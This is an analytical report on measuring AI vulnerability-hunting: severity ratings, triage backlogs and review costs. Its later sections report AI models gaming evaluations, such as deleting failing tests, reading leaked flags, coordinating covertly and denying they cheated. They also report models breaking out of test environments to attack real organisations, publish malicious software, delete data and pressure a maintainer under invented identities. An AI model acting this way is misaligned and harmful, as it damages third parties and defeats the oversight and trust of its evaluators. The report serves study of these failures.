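Anthropic's early claims about Mythos Preview depended on a much smaller set of reviews. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues announced that the model had found thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Expert contractors had manually reviewed 198 of its reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues said they couldn't be certain about the rest, but that if the pattern held, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

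Anthropic was sending its most severe bugs to the human reviewers first, so agreement about those is weak evidence about thousands of others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised Anthropic for extrapolating from so few reviews, but that is a smaller problem. A random sample of 198 would have been enough, since the true rate of exact agreement would then probably have been between 85% and 93%.

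By November, Anthropic could compare the model's ratings with the firms' on 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly on 88.0% of them and were within one level on 97.9%, almost the same as in April. Agreement differed greatly between levels.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms gave the same rating | Firms rated it lower | Firms rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | – |
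| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | – | 7 |

The firms agreed with only 56% of the model's "critical" ratings. Overall agreement is high mainly because the model had rated 60% of the findings "high", and the firms seldom changed those ratings.

Even these numbers may overstate the model's accuracy. Of the findings in the table that the model rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in one of those two levels. In May, the figure was only 69% of the findings they confirmed (1,094 of 1,587). The model or its instructions may have improved, but the difference may also come from which findings were counted. The table covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when it reports to maintainers, so a finding that a firm downgraded to medium or low was probably less likely to reach the ledger.

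Maintainers tend to give lower ratings still. Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, looked at the ledger's findings that had ratings from both Claude and a maintainer in September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security describes a smaller set of 27 published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview rated eight of them critical, but only one of the eight was still critical after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. The model overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated one.

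Two of these show what the model missed. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a program for coordinating long-running jobs, critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only jobs they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. Again, the attacker already needed powerful access. It is hard to learn from source code alone how people set up a program and whom they trust with its passwords. Anthropic says that the model rates severity without access to the maintainers' own rules, and that the outside firms give lower ratings because they take this context into account.

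Maintainers aren't neutral judges, though. A lower severity rating may make their project look better, and it also makes a repair less urgent. But they know their software, and no one else can say what it is supposed to prevent.

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, argues that Anthropic's results fall far short of its claims. Anthropic's ledger lists 7,349 findings, including 217 marked as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. Between early September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes. Garrity asks how the true positive rate could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% when the ledger contains far more duplicates and withdrawals than fixes.

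Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Poireault's article about the criticism appeared, but its published definitions answer part of it. Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them. In Anthropic's ledger, however, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates also count as true positives, so a rise in duplicates need not lower the true-positive rate. Counting them this way supports Garrity's broader complaint that the rate is a poor guide to how many distinct, new vulnerabilities Anthropic has found.

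KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found them correct, but found that Garrity had used the less favourable of two counts of fixes. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its article.

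By the higher count, maintainers have patched 12% of the findings reported to them. That is still low, although many of the reports are recent and software makers conventionally have 90 days before the details become public. KIberblick, which runs its own AI-assisted search and checks each finding before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The comparison is suggestive at best, because KIberblick's 120 reports to 15 projects put less pressure on maintainers than thousands of reports would.

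Other evidence better supports Garrity's concern about delay. In September, 18 of the findings whose details Anthropic had published turned out to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. These were real bugs, but the reports came too late to help.

VulnCheck also searched public records for CVEs (entries in the standard international catalogue of vulnerabilities) that it could attribute to Anthropic. It found 442, about 0.5% of those published so far in 2026, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes the small number exploited as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. This is weak evidence, because whether attackers use a flaw depends on what else is available to them and how quickly users install the fix. If Project Glasswing worked perfectly, attackers would exploit none of the flaws it found.

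In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a simpler objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found it odd that almost none of the reported vulnerabilities had a patch, and considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The ledger has since made it possible to hold Anthropic to its earlier claims, but outsiders still can't check a finding themselves until its details are public.

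### Rates without denominators

Companies that use the models on their own software have published other rates, and they are hard to compare.

| Case | Reported result | Share of what? | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard | 94.2% real | 6,376 findings chosen for review | Outside firms |
| curl, May 2026 | 1 vulnerability | 5 findings described as confirmed | Maintainers |
| curl, November 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities (11%) | All 45 reports in one batch | Maintainers |
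| Palo Alto Networks | About 30% false positives | Not reported | The company |
| Cloudflare | Fewer false positives than human testers | Not reported | The company |

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports the 30% false-positive rate for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The company used models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found 75 bugs, compared with five to ten in a normal month. If all 75 remained after review, and the 30% rate applies to the same batch, the models produced about 107 candidates, of which about 32 were false positives. Axios doesn't say whether either assumption is true. The rate fell as the company taught the models about the systems they were searching, so the 30% applies to a particular stage of the work.

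Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Its team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's account gives neither rate. The result also depends on which testers the model is compared with. In Lin and colleagues' test on a university network, the three highest-ranked professionals submitted no invalid findings, so no model could have beaten them on that measure.

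curl has the clearest denominators, but it is only one project. Its May batch consisted of five findings, of which the maintainers rejected three as false positives and classed one as an ordinary bug. Five is too few to estimate a rate. The November batch was larger, but the model itself had rated all but one of the findings low, so it isn't a fair test of how well the model finds serious flaws.

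The confirmation rate also depends on when it is measured. VulnCheck cited an interim result for the November batch, from when curl had published 34 of the reports. The maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine, so 24% of the decided reports were confirmed. Once they had considered all 45, the number confirmed had fallen to five, or 11%.

### What automatic filters remove

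People can't review every finding, so developers first use programs to discard the bad ones. The most reliable filters detect an observable failure. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues say that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find memory errors in the Firefox browser, and all 112 they reported proved to be real.

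"Perfectly" is accurate only if the goal is to establish that a bug exists. To trigger a crash, a model may call one part of a program directly, with an input that the rest of the program would never pass to it. The tool will correctly detect the error, but an attacker may have no way to cause it, so someone still has to judge whether the flaw is reachable.

The opposite mistake is to discard every finding the tool can't confirm. When the library's website shows a stranger's reservation, the code runs as written and no memory error occurs. A filter that accepted only memory errors would also have discarded a serious flaw of this general kind that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity.

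For such cases, developers often use a second model as a validator. After Anthropic finishes searching a project, it gives each report to a fresh copy of Mythos Preview and asks it to confirm whether the bug is "real and interesting". This removes bugs that are technically valid but affect very few users. The model has a good deal of discretion over what counts as "interesting". A flaw that occurs only in an unusual configuration may be serious for the few organisations that use it, and Palo Alto Networks found that models were getting better at combining several minor flaws into a working attack.

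A validator based on the same model may also repeat the original mistake, such as misreading how a program checks passwords. XBOW, a company that makes AI tools for penetration testing, found Mythos Preview "extremely powerful" at examining source code but less so at validating exploits. XBOW found the model too literal and conservative, and prone to overstating the practical importance of its findings. A validator with those tendencies could reject real flaws and let trivial ones through.

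Cisco had more success telling models to make checkable claims and then check them than telling them to be careful. For example, a tester with two accounts can check the claim "One member can read another member's reservation", whereas "The website handles reservations insecurely" is hard to test. Findings checked this way still need review. ARTEMIS tried to reproduce each finding before submitting it, but nearly half of the submissions from its GPT-5 version were invalid.

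A filter can raise the confirmed share simply by throwing away more real vulnerabilities. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are real:

| | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real findings kept | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| False positives kept | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| Confirmed share | 30% | 79% | 96% |
| Real findings discarded | 0 | 30 | 120 |

A maintainer with little time might prefer the strict filter because it produces almost no false alarms, but it also removes 40% of the real discoveries, so an evaluator who wants to know what the model can find should not prefer it. Someone who saw only the confirmed shares would think the model had improved a lot, although it produced the same 1,000 candidates each time.

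Sorting by the model's own severity ratings has a similar drawback. In the November comparison, the firms reviewed 438 findings that the model had rated medium or low, and they rated 38 of them (9%) high or critical, including five critical. The firms didn't choose the 438 at random, so the share may differ among the findings they haven't reviewed. But in May the model had rated nearly 17,000 candidates medium or low, and if even 1% of those were serious, about 170 serious flaws would be near the bottom of the queue.

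The only way to learn how many real findings a filter discards is to review a sample of the discards. Reviewers could draw the sample at random, mix it with findings that passed, and judge them all without knowing which ones the filter had discarded. If they confirmed 17 out of 100 discards from the strict filter above, they could estimate that it had discarded about 140 real vulnerabilities, reasonably close to the true figure of 120.

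## What human checking costs

Evaluators can find out what a filter has discarded only by reviewing findings that are probably worthless, which leaves less time for the promising ones. They face this kind of choice throughout their work, but they rarely report how long people worked. Model fees are easier to report because providers bill for them.

### Where experts spend their time

| Work | Reported | Not reported |
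|---|---|---|
| Building a hard range | Five months for Zero Energy | Team size, hours, cost |
| Providing a human comparison | $2,000 for each of ten professionals in the university test | The cost of recruiting and briefing them |
| Supervising live runs | A researcher watched every session of the university test | Hours, pay |
| Reading transcripts | How many people read in some studies, such as 58 to check ExploitGym's judge | Hours, pay |
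| Triage and report writing | Six firms reviewed 6,376 findings for Anthropic | Hours, pay, number of staff |
| Maintainers' work | curl's estimate of 30 minutes to three hours per person for each report | Hours for most other projects |

Rough estimates can fill some of the gaps. If each professional in the university test worked the ten hours requested, a researcher spent about 100 hours watching them and another 32 watching the two versions of ARTEMIS. Timing three experts on AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours, would cost about $7,200 at the study's rate of roughly $200 an hour.

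Reviewing transcripts could cost even more. Suppose a long run produces a transcript of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours and cost $3,000 at $60 an hour. This is why people read samples or use another model to select passages for review.

### Five months to build, 15 hours to solve

The 23 completed runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $6,700 in total, at median costs per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One person working full-time for five months at $60 an hour would cost about $45,000. AISI must have spent much more, since it built the range with an outside firm and had the design reviewed.

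AISI pays for the range only once and can reuse it, so over ten models the $45,000 would come to $4,500 each. But Zero Energy may not stay useful for that many models. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote after the Astra results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI expects to test models from other companies, and could still use Zero Energy to check whether those models are behind the two Astras. To tell whether a future model is better than the Astras, AISI will need a harder range or harder conditions on this one.

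Tests on real software show a similar imbalance. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which nine British government organisations used AI models to search their public code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The Centre doesn't say how many hours the staff worked. In one team, six AI agents in turn examined and challenged each finding, and a person still checked every line and dealt with the false positives. The £32 therefore leaves out the cost of having people establish whether a finding mattered. Some of the 407 turned out to be weaknesses that other defences already covered.

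### What reports cost the maintainers

The best published figures on triage come from curl. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each vulnerability report occupied three or four of the seven people on the project's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Some of the team might have only three hours a week for curl, so a single report could take up all of that time.

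At the time, about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the curl team handled about 20 reports for each genuine one, which would take 30 to 240 person-hours. Since 2019, curl had also paid more than $90,000 in rewards to the people who found 81 vulnerabilities. None of that money went to the people who checked the reports.

Invented reports have since almost disappeared, but the work is no lighter. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. If the earlier estimate still held, seven reports a week would take between 10.5 and 84 person-hours. The new reports are long, detailed and usually about something real, so the team can't dismiss them quickly. Someone also has to write a patch for each confirmed vulnerability, work out when it entered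 the code, and publish an advisory.

Stenberg works on curl full-time, typically 50 hours a week, and was working more than ever by May. The maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports in July. They used some of the time to review new features and improve the documentation, work that the reports had displaced and a count of triage hours would leave out. Paying customers could still get support during the break, but no new companies signed up for it.

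Since late October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg acknowledges that each report still takes as much work as before, and that attackers have slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix is released. When Anthropic's 45 reports arrived in November, Stenberg entered them into the public tracker over several days to spare the team, using a script and a lot of manual work. Many came with a suggested patch, but a person usually still had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

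Reporters could do some of this work. Stenberg asks them to start their reports with a short explanation written by a human, and to include a patch and a program that reproduces the problem. That may take the reporter an hour, but it can save time for three or four maintainers.

### A growing backlog

Anthropic has published enough to show how quickly reviewers are falling behind. The table compares Anthropic's dashboard in May with the November version.

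| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | +27 |
| Not reviewed | 21,119 | 31,590 | +64 |
| Confirmed but not reported to maintainers | 1,259 | 4,147 | +18 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |

The share of candidates that reviewers had checked rose from 8% to 17%, but the number of unchecked candidates still grew by half because models added more than three candidates for every one that people reviewed. The firms would have to more than triple their pace to stop the backlog growing. At their current pace, they would need a little over three years to clear the existing backlog, even if the models added no more candidates.

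These rates are approximate because Anthropic changed what it counts. The dashboard covered only Mythos Preview in May, but by November it also covered other Claude models, with findings going back to November 2025. Some candidates that look new may therefore be older findings that the May total left out. The May figures also included some findings that Anthropic had reviewed itself. The duplicates that Anthropic stopped counting in November don't affect the totals in the table.

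In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates, based on the 1,596 reports that maintainers had received in roughly 60 days. But 71% of those reports had skipped the outside review, so the estimate reflects how fast Anthropic can send reports more than how fast people can check them. It also assumes that no new candidates appear.

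Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem. The number of confirmed findings not yet sent to maintainers more than tripled between May and November. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. By May, several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. At that point, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

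Companies with security budgets have the same difficulty. In a July survey of more than 80 senior American security leaders, reported by Help Net Security, 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was that they detect more vulnerabilities than they can fix. Only 11% planned to invest next in more detection.

### What would it cost to review everything?

Nobody has published how long the six firms spend reviewing a finding. If each review took one hour, reviewing all 31,590 remaining candidates would take about 17.6 person-years, at 1,800 working hours a year. At $60 an hour, this would cost $1.9 million.

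The total is proportional to the hours per finding. The table also uses curl's range of 1.5 to 12 person-hours and the $200 an hour that professionals were paid in the university study.

| Person-hours per finding | Person-years | Cost at $60 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 17.6 | $1.9 million | $6.3 million |
| 1.5 (curl's low estimate) | 26.3 | $2.8 million | $9.5 million |
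| 12 (curl's high estimate) | 210.6 | $22.7 million | $75.8 million |

curl's figures are the best available, but they may not fit Anthropic's firms. Several curl maintainers examine each report, whereas a firm might assign one person. On the other hand, curl's maintainers know their own code, and a firm may have to install and learn an unfamiliar program before it can reproduce anything. Times also vary a lot within a project. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) says that an assessment can last from hours to several days, and that the team quickly closes most reports.

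The firms' pace gives a rough check on these numbers. At 27 findings a day, they review nearly 10,000 a year. That would take between five and six full-time reviewers at one hour per finding, about eight at 1.5 hours, or 66 at 12 hours. The six firms could have 66 reviewers between them, but an average review time near the bottom of the range seems more likely.

A large AI developer could probably afford a few million dollars, so the price of review alone doesn't explain the backlog. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find, and developers have less reason to hire them while thousands of confirmed findings have yet to reach maintainers. The totals in the table exclude the maintainers' time.

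### The method that looked cheapest

It is easy to underestimate how much review a method will need. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. They tried three methods, each of which took more human effort to start than the one before:

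- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported what looked insecure.
- An autonomous agent tried to reach forbidden information in the running system. Staff had to build this as a proper evaluation first.
- A security researcher worked with a model interactively, approved every action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand.

Having the model read the source code produced the most reports of "high" and "critical" flaws. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many were less serious than the model suggested or could not be exploited. Some described deliberate design tradeoffs. In other cases, the model had not looked for a protection elsewhere in the code that already dealt with the problem. This method was the easiest to start, but sorting its reports took so long that it used the most human time.

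The other two methods both found a weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's data through five linked steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000.

AISI concludes that the methods with more human investment gave more conclusive results. This is true of the effort people put in before and during the runs, but when time spent afterwards is included, the least conclusive method took the most human time. When an agent has reached forbidden data, reviewers already know much of what they would have to ask about a report based on source code, such as whether an attacker can get to the flaw and whether another defence blocks it.

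This evidence comes from one exercise on one platform. AISI doesn't give the hours for any method, so readers can't calculate how much time the extra preparation saved. The reviewers also had unusual access to the people who designed the system, and outside reviewers of the same reports would probably have needed longer. Testing a running system requires a safe copy of it, which isn't always available.

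### How to spend limited review time

The best use of a reviewer's time depends on what somebody wants to know.

| Way of choosing | Question it answers | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-looking findings first | Which flaws need repair most urgently? | How reliable the other findings are |
| Random audit | What share of all candidates is real? | Where most of the serious flaws are |
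| Two independent reviews of a subset | Would another expert reach the same verdict? | Whether both experts are wrong |
| Automatic screening first | How can reviewers confirm the most flaws per hour? | How many real flaws the screen discarded |

Maintainers who want to protect their users should usually start with the findings rated most severe, though those ratings can be wrong. The firms kept only 56% of the "critical" ratings they reviewed. Estimating a model's accuracy instead requires checking a random sample of findings. Auditing 400 findings at 1.5 hours each would take 600 hours and cost $36,000 at $60 an hour. The firms could do it in about 15 days at their current pace.

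Having two experts review each finding doubles the cost, so it makes sense only for a sample. If they agreed on 90% of 200 findings, the true agreement rate would probably be between 86% and 94%. A low rate would mean that published shares depend heavily on who reviewed the findings. Even a high rate would be less informative if both experts worked for outside firms, because neither may know what the project is meant to prevent. A maintainer would be a better second reviewer, but maintainers' time is the hardest to get.

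Automatic screening can save a great deal of time, up to a point. The last section's example had 1,000 candidates, of which 300 were real. At 1.5 hours per review, the costs would be:

| | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings to review | 1,000 | 340 | 187 |
| Hours of review | 1,500 | 510 | 281 |
| Real vulnerabilities confirmed | 300 | 270 | 180 |
| Hours per real vulnerability | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

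The moderate filter saves 990 hours and loses 30 real vulnerabilities, or one for every 33 hours saved. Switching to the strict filter saves only another 230 hours and loses 90 more real vulnerabilities, or one for about every two and a half hours saved.

A review team can combine these approaches. For every ten findings they check, Anthropic's firms could pick one at random from the whole backlog and the other nine from the flaws that look most dangerous. They would then complete a random audit of 400 about every five months.

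## Checking that a run shows what its score says

Unread transcripts attract less attention than unread vulnerability reports, because every run already has a score and no maintainer is waiting for an answer. Reviewers read transcripts to check whether successes show the ability being tested and whether failures show a lack of it. In 2026, reviewers also discovered that models in some runs had attacked real organisations.

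### Reading by hand and with models

If a model returns the flag from the library's website, a reviewer can work backwards from the message that contains the flag to see where it came from. The success is probably genuine if the model fetched the reservation with its own script, but it isn't if the model read the flag in a stray configuration file. In a failed run, the reviewer looks for the point where progress stopped and tries to work out whether the cause was a refusal, a faulty tool, an exhausted budget or a lack of skill.

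AISI systematically analysed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found refusals, tool faults and failures typical of particular models. Few teams can do this by hand for every test, and spot checks miss rare problems. If 1% of runs are spurious successes, someone who reads 20 runs at random has about an 82% chance of seeing none of them. They would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

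CAISI, the American government's testing centre, uses other AI models to search its transcripts, and people check the passages those models mark. NIST, its parent agency, describes how staff built the system. They began with reviewer models that marked too much, such as every internet search, then read the marked passages and tightened the instructions. They also gave each transcript to several reviewer models and used the disagreements to find unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, because puzzle designers hide flags in such odd places that an honest solution can look like cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for applying these methods, and a joint paper on them with AISI and others.

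Model reviewers reduce the number of transcripts people have to read, but people still have to read some. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain a spurious success. If it catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 transcripts, people have to read 585 transcripts, 495 of them false alarms, and ten spurious successes stay in the results. AISI estimates how much its monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people have already found. This test can't reveal kinds of cheating that both people and the monitor miss, and AISI treats its counts as minimums.

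Reviewers have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote, because a model's answers and written reasoning often don't reveal cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models asked whether they had cheated did not reliably admit it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of its cases.

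### Where spurious successes come from

Sometimes a model can find the answer during the test. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions, contained a solution, and that models had found it. Other models looked up walkthroughs that competitors had posted online. This differs from memorisation because it can happen even when the model has never seen the puzzle before.

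A model can also reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. In ExploitGym, models captured flags through a different flaw from the assigned one. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o had to use a particular vulnerability to take down a server, but it overloaded the server with data instead. The scoring program recorded a success because the server had stopped responding.

Some scoring programs check the wrong thing. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs in real software, and a program scores each fix by running tests. OpenAI's o4-mini passed some of the tests by deleting a failing check, which left the bug in place.

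Outside help is harder to spot because it may not appear in the transcript of the run that benefits. A person might restart a stuck program or suggest where to look next. Agents can also help one another. In an AISI test in July 2026, one agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had set up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Scores from such runs don't measure what one agent can do from a clean start.

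### How often models cheat

CAISI searched old logs from its own evaluations, and people validated every successful case that NIST reports:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Looked up a published flag or walkthrough | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without the assigned vulnerability | Several, by at least five models |
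| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without a proper repair | 5 by o4-mini |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the software that contained the repair | 2 by o3 |

The fewer tasks a benchmark has, the more each invalid pass inflates the score. Each model attempted each SWE-bench task once, so o4-mini's five invalid passes raised its score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, a single task is worth almost seven points, and several models found the same loopholes.

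Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct.

AISI counted attempts to cheat in its own cyber tests, including those that failed. Its monitor detected cheating in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs (67 of 475), 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, 9.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's. If every model had about 475 runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. Staff read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes results, and as far as AISI knows, they have not missed any successful cheating, so these rates should not be read as the share of published successes that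 are spurious.

Some of this behaviour broke rules that the evaluators had stated badly or not at all. CAISI had never told models not to search for Cybench walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the source code reasonable. A model that takes such a rule literally will do worse than an equally skilled model that ignores it. After CAISI rewrote its rules, its reviewer models raised fewer false alarms.

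Evaluators then have to decide how to score the runs that cheated. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. Research & Development World reports three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon, all from the same runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
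| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The usual rule stops a model from gaining by cheating, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids assuming that it couldn't, but here it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

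### Why a capable model may fail

Refusals are the easiest cause of missed capability to recognise, but only if someone checks the run itself. A scoring program gives zero both to a model that refuses a task and to one that works on it for hours and fails.

A poor harness is harder to spot, because the mistakes it causes look like the model's own in the transcript. The best way to detect one is to run the same model in different harnesses. On the university network, GPT-5 beat five of ten professionals in one harness and none in another. Even a small change, such as adding reminders, can alter the results, as it did on ExploitBench.

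A small budget can also hide ability. Looser limits doubled Sol's score on OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws. Evaluators often give newer models larger budgets, which complicates comparisons with older ones. On The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, but stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew, so a fair comparison with those two has to use results at 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so its results at the larger budget are less certain.

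Even a perfect model would fail in a broken environment. The surest check is to run a known solution before and after the test, in case something stopped working in between. Without a known solution, reviewers have to look for signs of a fault, such as a server that never answers any model. An impossible task can also be dangerous. When AISI accidentally set one, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert, though no damage resulted.

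Finally, a model's beliefs about the test can change what it does. It might deliberately underperform because it suspects that somebody is measuring it, or stop because it thinks the target is real. An internal Anthropic model stopped for the second reason during a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic wanted this behavior, but a program that checks only for a flag would record it as a failure.

Researchers can study such effects by restarting a run from the middle, changing the evidence the model sees and checking whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this after several models had attacked real targets. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model usually continued its attack when Anthropic restarted it several times from similar points, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The same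 method could show whether a model does worse when it has reason to suspect it is being tested.

### Test runs that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Other evaluators then began to look through their own records.

| Evaluation | When the runs took place | What went wrong in the setup | How people found out |
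|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four cases | January 2026 onwards | Internet access left open by mistake, no stated limits on targets | Search of old transcripts |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Internet access left open on purpose, no live monitoring, errors in some prompts | Alert about outgoing data |
| Meta | Not public | Internet access left open by mistake | Irregular told the developers in late July |
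| Google | May | Same fault as the other developers' cases | Irregular told the developers in late July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs. In two days, staff found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

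Before this, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 from this set would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs. Even the larger search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which staff found while preparing material for METR's independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine, which found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

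In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, copied user data and deleted records. The internal model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into real systems.

In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw individual outputs from the run without the earlier context. A new monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript also missed the attack, because it accepted the model's reasoning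 that the environment was simulated. The search of 481 million transcripts relied on a model's judgement too, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

AISI had given the models open internet access so that they could download tools, as was common in cyber evaluations, and had switched off the developers' filters. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort that later agents joined, so nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

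The worst attempt was to slip malicious code into an open-source project, using invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the fourth day of the activity, and staff ended every run within an hour. They found that errors in some prompts had made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the errors can't be the whole explanation.

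Irregular was also the evaluator in the Meta and Google cases. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta says one of its models exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Irregular says the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems. Google says the model thought the systems were part of the test and stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar claim about its own models' beliefs nine days earlier.

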